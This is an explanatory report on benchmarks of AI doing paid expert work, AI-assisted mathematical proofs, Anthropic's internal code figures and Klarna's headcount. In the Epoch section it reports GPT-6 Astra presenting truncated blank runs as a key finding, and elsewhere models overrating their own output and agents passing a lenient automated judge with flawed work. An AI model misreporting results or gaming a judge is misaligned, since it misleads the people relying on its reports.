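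A task is a written request, usually with files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to quote a price to a customer. The model gets the customer's request and a price list, and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards online and submit a spreadsheet.

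OpenAI's published results cover 220 of the tasks. Graders from the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's, without labels. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders could sometimes guess which work was the model's, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Much stronger models have come out since. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, but it ranks models only against one another, so it can't show how often they match a professional.

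If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time and split the other comparisons evenly, each would win or tie 57% of comparisons. The right benchmark on this test is therefore 57% rather than 100%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that level and won more than twice as often as it lost.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of their ratings, these experts called the model's work "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they preferred it to the professional's. In the rest, about half, they called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If those ratings hold for all of GPT-5's losses, roughly four in five of its products were usable, although graders had preferred only 39%.

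OpenAI's estimate of a 1.12-fold speedup with GPT-5 allows the model only one attempt. The cost falls slightly more, by a factor of 1.18. The expert could also keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is then

**(running time + review time) ÷ chance of success**

For GPT-5 this is (4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes, compared with 404 by hand. The expert works 1.39 times as fast, and the cost per task falls from $361 to about $220. But with GPT-4o, which succeeded an eighth of the time, an expert who kept trying would take more than twice as long as by hand. With these review times, repeated attempts save time only if the model's success rate is above about 28%. At GPT-5.2 Pro's success rate of 74%, the expected time would be about 153 minutes.

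The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. But a task the model has already failed is probably one of the harder ones, though the expert can explain what went wrong.

Some of GPT-5's failures were also easy to prevent. More than half of the PDF files it made contained stray black squares. A longer prompt that told it to look at its pages before submitting them eliminated the squares. Together with other small changes, the prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points.

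GDPval leaves out much of the work that comes before and around such a task. The prompt contains everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to work out what her manager wants and where the figures are. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, mostly by removing this kind of guidance. GDPval also excludes tasks that require conversations with other people, a company's own software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast or analysis of a period that is now over, so a newer model with web access can look up what happened.

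### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on work that clients had bought. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests. They collected 240 projects from freelancers, mostly on the hiring website Upwork. Each project included a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. One asked for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another asked for a new arrangement of a well-known film song, which took 30 hours.

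The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. The model receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then compare their work and decide by majority whether the model's is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Any two evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, much more often than on GDPval, probably because most early results were obviously bad.

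In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5% of the total. These were cheap projects, together worth $1,720 out of about $144,000 for the full set. Mazeika and colleagues categorized the problems they saw across all the agents they tested.

| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
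| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some deliverables had more than one problem. An agent might submit an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or draw a house that looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

The scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the July 2026 result, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the November result.

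| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

A score of 41.3% means that the model's work would be good enough on 99 of the 240 projects, each of which a client once paid a freelancer to do. In Anthropic's table, two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both score about 21%.

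Part of the rise came from giving the agents more time, more software and feedback on their drafts. In the original test they had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that reviewed each draft like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. But this extra help can't explain most of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%. In July, when every model had similar tools, Fable 5 passed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8.

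A larger budget also helped Fable 5, which could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. If every attempt had cost the full $150, a 15.8% pass rate would have meant about $950 in model fees for each accepted project, more than a freelancer charged on average. At a 41.3% pass rate, the fees would have been about $360. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so the true costs were lower, but a cheap freelancer could still cost less than a model on the many projects worth $200 or less.

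The failures have also become harder to see. One project in the July test asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem until a builder needed the measurements. For another client, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but close inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were crudely made.

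These percentages don't measure how much of all remote work a model could do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Evaluators must be able to judge the work by looking or listening, so the index contains a lot of design, video and sound. Models used to be especially weak at these, which made the 2.5% a poor guide to how they would have done on reports and spreadsheets. The freelancers also chose which of their old projects to sell to the researchers, and may have picked ones that went well.

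### Epoch AI's Automation Reports

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, began testing models on its own staff's work in February 2026. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done. The agents failed all three, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research, and experiment planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model got about as much context as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch then checked each result against a list of requirements for staff doing the same task, and a model passed only if it met them all.

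In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, with work that met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce, too low, and in 22% of the runs the model being tested was cut off before it could answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these blank results as a key finding about what the models could not do. A careful researcher would have looked at the blanks, raised the limit and run the experiment again.

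This mistake is hard to find. The conclusion follows from the data, and someone who read only the written report might well believe it. To discover the problem, she would have to open the individual runs and work out why so many were empty. Fixing it means repeating the experiment and rewriting whatever depended on it, even if the work met most of the other requirements on the list.

Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to copy when it made a graphic, but it packed so much information into the chart that readers would have struggled to see the point. Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models generally did best when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to infer a standard from examples or decide what mattered.

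Newer models were tested in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre well enough to meet Epoch's standard for contractors, which is lower than its standard for employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

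Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why there were no passes. It had removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will always appear unable to do the remaining ones. Eleven tasks from one research group are also a small sample, and few employers need people to design experiments on language models.

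### Benchmark scores and finished work

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score roughly the same on Epoch's index of results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, but are 17 points apart on Epoch's real tasks. Hong and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be misleading because benchmark designers prefer questions that are easy to grade, often compare a model with earlier models instead of people, and can't always stop developers from training for the test.

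Companies rely on such scores in their announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, promises "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks". It cites simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is faster, but these times cover only the model's work. A person who has to check the result may save much less time, or none if she was doing something else while the model worked.

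Tests based on whole pieces of work are closer to what employers pay for, but their results still differ widely. Brand and Burnham compared three of these tests in the same month, which removes most of the effect of newer models. One was APEX-Agents, in which models do tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| Test | Average time by hand | What counts as success | Best score, February 2026 |
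|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | A professional finds it at least as good as a colleague's work | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | It contains the facts on a checklist | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 4% |

Task length doesn't fully explain the differences in scores, because the middle row has the shortest tasks but a much lower score than GDPval. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but on the Remote Labor Index they did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The Center for AI Safety points out that transcribing music is quick for a trained musician but still too hard for the models, while digital drawing that takes a person hours may take a model minutes.

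The context a model receives seems to matter more. GDPval supplies only the files that the task requires. In APEX-Agents, those files are mixed in with duplicates, half-finished projects and papers about other clients, as they would be in a real office. But APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, so the extra files can't explain the whole gap between the two. Epoch comes closest to ordinary office work, because the models it tests have to find out how the organisation does things.

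The strictness of the pass mark matters at least as much. Suppose a model writes a report that satisfies 82% of a manager's requirements. On Epoch's test, the report scores 82% but doesn't pass. On GDPval, it might win if the professional's report is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators would decide whether a client would accept it, and the model would get full credit or none. Fable 5.2's 82% and 41.3% are therefore compatible, and neither can be used to predict the other on different work.

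Even the ranking of models can change with the choice of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2, with scores of 19.3% and 16.4%. GDPx, made by the research company SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields where the company thinks the strongest models are worth their price, such as chip design, trading and law. It deliberately omits ordinary work that cheaper models could do. Scores are lower partly because some legal and financial tasks give no credit for a partly correct answer, and because safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An advertiser could cite a real test to describe the same model as either 82% or 16% capable of expert work.

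### The work of finding the failures

The checking formula shows how much time these success rates would save an expert who is responsible for the result. In this example, she could do the job in ten hours, and she does it by hand whenever the model fails.

| Share of jobs the model gets right | Total time if prompting and checking take 30 minutes | Total time if they take 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
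| 2.5% | 10.3 hours | 12.8 hours |
| 41% | 6.4 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 82% | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours |

At 41%, quick checking saves her more than a third of her time and slow checking saves about a tenth. The three-hour figure is close to what GDPval's ratio of review time to working time would give. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index needed only 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the model's work with the freelancer's finished version, which a real client wouldn't have.

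The bottom row assumes a model that gets 82% of jobs right. On Epoch's tasks, Fable 5.2 instead met 82% of the requirements and left something to repair every time. If the repairs took 18% of the original time, the total with slow checking would again be 4.8 hours. But if the work lacked a sound experiment, and fixing that took six hours, the total would be nine hours. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements first, in which case the remaining 18% will take more than 18% of the original time.

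She may also overlook some failures. Suppose she checks 100 jobs and misses one failure in ten. If the model gets 41 right, she accepts about six faulty jobs, or one in eight of all those she accepts. If it gets 82 right, she accepts about two, or one in fifty. The better model is much safer, provided that its mistakes are as easy to notice. If she missed half of the better model's mistakes, about one in ten of the jobs she accepted would be faulty. Mollick found that Fable 5.2's weaknesses were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder even to describe.

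Review by another model helps to improve drafts, as the agent that acted as a critic did, but clients can't yet rely on it to decide when work needs no more checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when people had accepted 6.3%. The judge had the same trouble with professional software as the models it was grading, so it was unlikely to open a 3D file and discover that a picture was fake. In Epoch's November test, models also rated their own output above better human work. Automatic checking is easier in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

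The expert can avoid some of the checking if she knows which jobs the model does well. Suppose it passes 80% of sound-editing projects and 10% of architectural ones. An agency that does equal numbers of each would see an average of 45%, but it could give the model only the sound editing and leave the architecture to its architects. Its sound editors would then be more likely to lose work than its architects. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how the model will affect a particular job, and results for each type of work would be far more useful.

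### Do the models still need experts?

Models clearly still need an expert for much professional work. Fable 5.2 failed more than half of the freelance projects, and no model finished any of Epoch's tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its staff. These tests are also easier than a job in some ways, since nobody changes their mind partway through or complains about the work. Brand and Burnham argued in February that even perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that models could replace whole occupations. They expected people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

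But the 2.5% result from October 2025 would have been a poor basis for planning a career in freelance design. The best pass rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% between July and November 2026. The best average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, although OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%. Models presumably completed the easiest projects first, so we can't assume that scores will keep rising at the same rate. Still, experts whose jobs are safe because models make mistakes could lose that protection if the models keep improving.

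The economic effects may also come more suddenly than the rise in scores. Hong and colleagues suggest that these effects have lagged behind AI's test results because a person still has to check and fix work that is 65% right. Going from 40% to 80% of the requirements makes that person faster, but going from 80% to 100% could remove her from the task, as began to happen with Epoch's basic charts.

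Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model able to do all current remote work would differ from earlier machines. Those machines did particular tasks, so displaced workers could learn something the machines couldn't do. A model that could do all remote work would need general skills, and could probably learn the new jobs too. That would weaken the reinstatement effect, by which new tasks have made up for automated ones in the past. However, passing 41% of a selected set of projects is far from doing all remote work, and the model would also have to cost less than people at the new tasks.

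All three tests compare a model with a professional, and none includes an expert working with the model. OpenAI's estimates of time saved come from a formula, not from observing people repair drafts. Researchers could measure the time saved by giving Fable 5.2's rejected projects to freelancers and timing how long they take to make them acceptable. If a 29-hour project needs two hours of repairs, the freelancer is still necessary but can take on many more clients. If it needs 25 hours, the client gains little by using the model first.

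## Mathematics and AI research, where models do the largest share

In the autumn of 2026, models still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. But models from three companies proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and Anthropic reported that Claude was writing most of the company's code. These are the strongest cases for substitution in expert work, although people still did part of the work, and their share varied from case to case.

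### Who did what in three proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to the value given by a known formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge was trying to combine two very different ideas that appeared together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work towards a realistic setting where the same trick might succeed. Claude then supplied many of the ideas, such as linking a construction called a theta lift into a chain whose length grows with the square root of the numbers involved. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result,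 to 16 November.

OpenAI's main result that month was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension using a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a machine-checked version the next day. 杨 does not name any mathematician who guided the model.

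The third proof, which Google DeepMind posted on 2 December, concerns factorisation. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems there can be several, and the class group measures how badly uniqueness fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups. DeepMind's agents proved that, for one family of number systems, the part of the class group called the 5-torsion has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians had settled the corresponding question for 3 in 1971, but not for 5. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) identifies Carlo Pagano, of Concordia University, as the only human collaborator.

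| Stage | Riemann hypothesis | Local smoothing | Class groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge | OpenAI | DeepMind |
| Strategy | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Model | Agents, with guidance from Pagano |
| Proof | Mostly Claude | Model | Agents |
| Checking | Computer, after people had vetted the statement | Computer | Computer |
| Explanation | Unfinished; several mathematicians, with models | Model's own paper; OpenAI asked outside experts to organise study groups | Two papers, 261 pages in total |

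Choosing the problem was the easy part in all three cases, because earlier mathematicians had already worked out which questions were worth asking. Proving Sogge's conjecture does not show that a model could have proposed it.

### Did Claude need Alpöge?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He says a brilliant mathematician drove the work for months.

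The closest thing to a test of Claude working alone came in August, when Anthropic asked an unreleased version to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved something new about the function at the centre of the problem. Scientific American reports that the model tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 sub-agents, while people offered little more than encouragement. Claude recommended that a number theorist validate the findings, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians, including Alpöge, then examined them.

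Mathematicians alone had failed since 1859, Claude alone failed in August, and Alpöge with Claude succeeded in November, which looks like enhancement. But Claude may have improved in those three months, and OpenAI's October result gave Alpöge and Claude a starting point that Claude had lacked in August. To settle the question, someone would have to give the November model the same material without Alpöge.

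In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wonders how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill in directing AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power, and suspects it is some of both. The difference matters to other mathematicians because they could learn the skill but would still lack access to Anthropic's computing power.

Models can also produce new results without expert guidance. On 25 November, Google posted six papers in mathematics and theoretical computer science produced by Cogentic, the agent system that also worked on the class-group proof. Cogentic started from only the problem statements, and no mathematician took part, according to *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026). One paper improved a limit, unchanged since 1992, on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. These problems are less famous than the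 Riemann hypothesis, but researchers had been paid to work on them.

### Why mathematics suits the models

All three proofs exist in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is correct. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

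Automatic checking also makes a low success rate acceptable, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. If an expert had also needed a week to check each of the 4,000 attempts, checking would have added almost eleven weeks of skilled work per result, and the project would probably not have been worth starting.

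Only 42% of OpenAI's results had the protection of a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the others because of a sign error.

An automatic check also helps in training. A developer can let a model attempt a huge number of problems and reward it whenever a proof passes, without paying anyone to grade the attempts. Doing the same with legal advice would be more expensive.

People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct to a casual reader. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted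 proof.

A more realistic danger is that the Lean code proves a true statement that differs from the one in the paper. Buzzard says this code did not even state the paper's main theorem for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed so.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof the company Axiom recently formalised, is at the other extreme. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. For results like this, experts now have to check only the definitions instead of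 the whole proof, though that can still be a lot of work.

The same tools can enhance a mathematician's work. Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI to translate his papers into Lean and has published instructions for others to do the same. He still chooses the problems, and he can find his mistakes before a referee does.

### Understanding the results

Alpöge released the Riemann proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it, which the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called "frankly completely outrageous". Persiflage disagrees, arguing that an author no longer has to understand a proof for it to exist, and that Alpöge could hardly have thrown this one away. He compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf, though he later conceded that this gives him too little credit. Persiflage writes that "the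 work on RH can begin" now that others can try to understand the proof.

That work has started. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the argument in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in familiar terms but proves none of them outright, so for now the reader has to rely on the Lean code for the rest.

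Even a short paper can be hard to learn from. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a post on the computer scientist Henry Yuen's website, says that OpenAI's model explains routine preparation at length but introduces the crucial idea deep in the paper as though it were obvious. A Lean proof exists, but the post says "that doesn't give me any understanding." OpenAI itself describes the October manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

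Explanation could be automated too. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Alpöge had described a written version running to over 250,000 pages, which Marcus repeated as a criticism, but Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that Alpöge later said this was a joke. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also promises better exposition in future releases.

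Models may soon write good explanations, but people will still have to read them to understand the results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless one is happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. If models can build on one another's proofs without anyone understanding them, human understanding will still be valuable to the people who have it, but companies may not pay for it.

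For now, the burden falls on the field's institutions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. Its programme committee (2026) explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

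The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions. In November, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665, despite the limit. Reviewers therefore have about twice as many papers to assess, like the programmers whose colleagues doubled their pull requests. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but the committee still has to decide which papers deserve a place in the programme.

Universities have a similar problem when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory professors who no longer think a long list of theorems is good evidence of ability. They propose that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

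These rules show that theorists still have plenty of judging and explaining to do. They are weaker evidence that only people can do this work, because the committee chose to require a human in the video when it could have asked for a model's summary. It also already lets reviewers use AI.

Under the definition used here, models now partly substitute for mathematicians in proving theorems, since they do work that universities pay mathematicians to do. But no department had budgeted for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and no one lost a job when it arrived. Most mathematicians also teach, which Lean does not automate.

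### Anthropic's code and research

AI companies use their own models heavily, and Anthropic has published more figures about this than most. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, according to the company's S-1, Claude made over 90% of code contributions that month. The filing also states that in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic produced both figures itself, but they are probably accurate because a false figure in an S-1 could lead to lawsuits.

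The two numbers seem inconsistent. If engineers now produce 45 times as much code and Claude writes 90% of it, the 10% written by people is still 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. That is hard to believe, since engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. Claude's share may be far above 90% by volume, or the two figures may count different things, such as finished changes and lines of code.

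Neither figure measures output. Demirer and colleagues found that releases on GitHub rose far less than lines of code. METR's rough estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also suggests that output grew less than the amount of code.

A 45-fold increase in code and a twofold increase in progress are quite compatible. Suppose an engineer used to spend half of her time coding, and that work becomes 45 times as fast while the rest stays the same. Her total output rises by

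**1 ÷ (0.5/45 + 0.5) = 1.96 times**

This is METR's formula for total uplift when code cannot replace other work. The close match is partly luck, because the real share of coding is unknown and progress in AI also depends on computing power.

The third figure is about who directs the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a weakness because "leading" is a matter of judgement and Epoch has found that models rate their own output above better human work. A constant bias could inflate the level but would not by itself produce such a steep rise. The rise would be less certain if Anthropic changed the model that did the rating between February and August.

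A rising share also doesn't mean that people lead less research than before. Suppose researchers led 100 projects in February and still led 100 in August, while Claude led 35 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude's share would be 35 ÷ 135, or 26%. It would also be 26% if Claude had taken over 26 of the original 100, so readers can't tell from the published share whether Claude is adding to the research people lead or replacing some of it.

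Anthropic grew quickly, so it did not use Claude to shrink its workforce. But its headcount includes salespeople and lawyers, and doesn't show how many engineers it would have hired without Claude. Bot Mutiny reports that agents have reduced Anthropic's entry-level hiring. The company certainly would not have hired 45 engineers for each one it had in 2024, so most of the extra code can't have replaced anyone.

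Anthropic is also an unusual employer. It pays less for Claude than its customers do, and its engineers know the model better than anyone. Its investors will fund almost any amount of additional research, whereas a bank that doubled its programmers' output might not have twice as much work for them.

### How much of this carries over to other work?

After the Riemann proof, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", as Mowshowitz reports. Yudkowsky was worried mainly about AI that improves AI. Parts of that work can be definitely tested. For example, a researcher who wants a training script to run faster can time it after each change, and agents can try hundreds of changes overnight.

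Other parts of AI research have no such test. GPT-6 Astra's experiment for Epoch, for example, was flawed because the model misinterpreted the blank results. AI research therefore falls between mathematics and ordinary office work, and we should expect models to take over the measurable parts first.

Many professions have measurable parts too. A program can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists or that a company's accounts add up, but not that the argument will persuade a judge or that the company has valued an unsold building reasonably. Buzzard's example from Fermat suggests why this is difficult to fix. Even in mathematics, where the language is exact, an innocent-looking statement can be wrong. A client who asks for "a good contract" has not stated anything a computer could check, and would need a lawyer to work out what to ask for.

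Another model could judge the work, but current models are poor substitutes for Lean. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did, so at best about a third of those it approved were good enough. More attempts could even do harm, because an agent that keeps trying until such a judge approves its work will often stop at the first attempt with a flaw the judge fails to detect. If the agent keeps trying until Lean accepts its proof, it ends up with a correct one.

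Models can still improve at work that no program can check, as they did on the Remote Labor Index, where people had to grade the projects. Automatic checking matters most in determining whether an employer can remove the expert while the model still fails often. Lean rejects failed proofs, so a mathematician can ignore thousands of them, but a hospital has no such check for a wrong diagnosis that looks just like a right one.

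Models could also replace experts if their failures became rare. Employers rely on their accountants' qualifications and record of good work, check only a sample of what they do, and expect them to answer for mistakes. They could treat a model similarly, without any equivalent of Lean, if its errors were few enough and somebody else accepted the liability. Establishing that a model was reliable enough would take longer than checking a proof, because an employer may not learn for years whether a contract or a valuation was sound.

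## What happened to jobs

Some employers announced that AI had taken over people's work without waiting for proof that the AI was reliable. Enough time has passed to see what happened to their staff. Other companies have blamed AI for layoffs, sometimes with little evidence. Economists have also searched payroll records and surveys for effects that no company announced.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. According to Fortune (2024), the chatbot handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and the company was reportedly considering a share offering.

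In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Headlines presented this as a reversal, including *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). The plan was narrower. *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* (PYMNTS) describes a trial of remote workers who Klarna hoped would eventually replace the few thousand agents it used through outside firms. Less than two weeks later, *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) reported that Siemiatkowski had clarified his remarks. By late 2025 Klarna had increased its claim, saying its AI did the work of 853 full-time staff, according to Computer Weekly.

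Klarna's workforce shrank from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. The company stopped hiring and did not replace most people who left. Klarna (2026) reported in its results for the end of 2025 that headcount had fallen 49% in three years while revenue had grown 104%. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, gives a higher 2022 figure of more than 7,000. AI can't explain the whole fall from that figure, because Klarna laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

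The chatbot explains only part of the decline. Many of the support agents worked for outside firms, so replacing them would not reduce Klarna's headcount. Even if all 853 had been Klarna employees, they would account for only a third of the 2,620-person drop. Klarna credits AI with much of the rest, which is plausible for a company that doubled its revenue with half the staff, though it may also have had more people than it needed in 2022.

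Klarna supplied all of these figures. The headcount is the most reliable, because a listed company can get into legal trouble for misstating it. "The work of 853 staff" depends on Klarna's estimate of how many chats a person would have handled. Klarna made its first claim before its September 2025 share offering, which raised $1.37 billion, but has kept making such claims since.

Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without any layoffs, because about 20% leave each year. If Klarna hired nobody, it would fall below 2,000 in two years (3,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1,920), so his forecast leaves room to replace roughly half of those who leave. He also says pay has risen by nearly 50%. The people who stayed have therefore done well, and AI has mostly replaced contractors and people Klarna would otherwise have hired.

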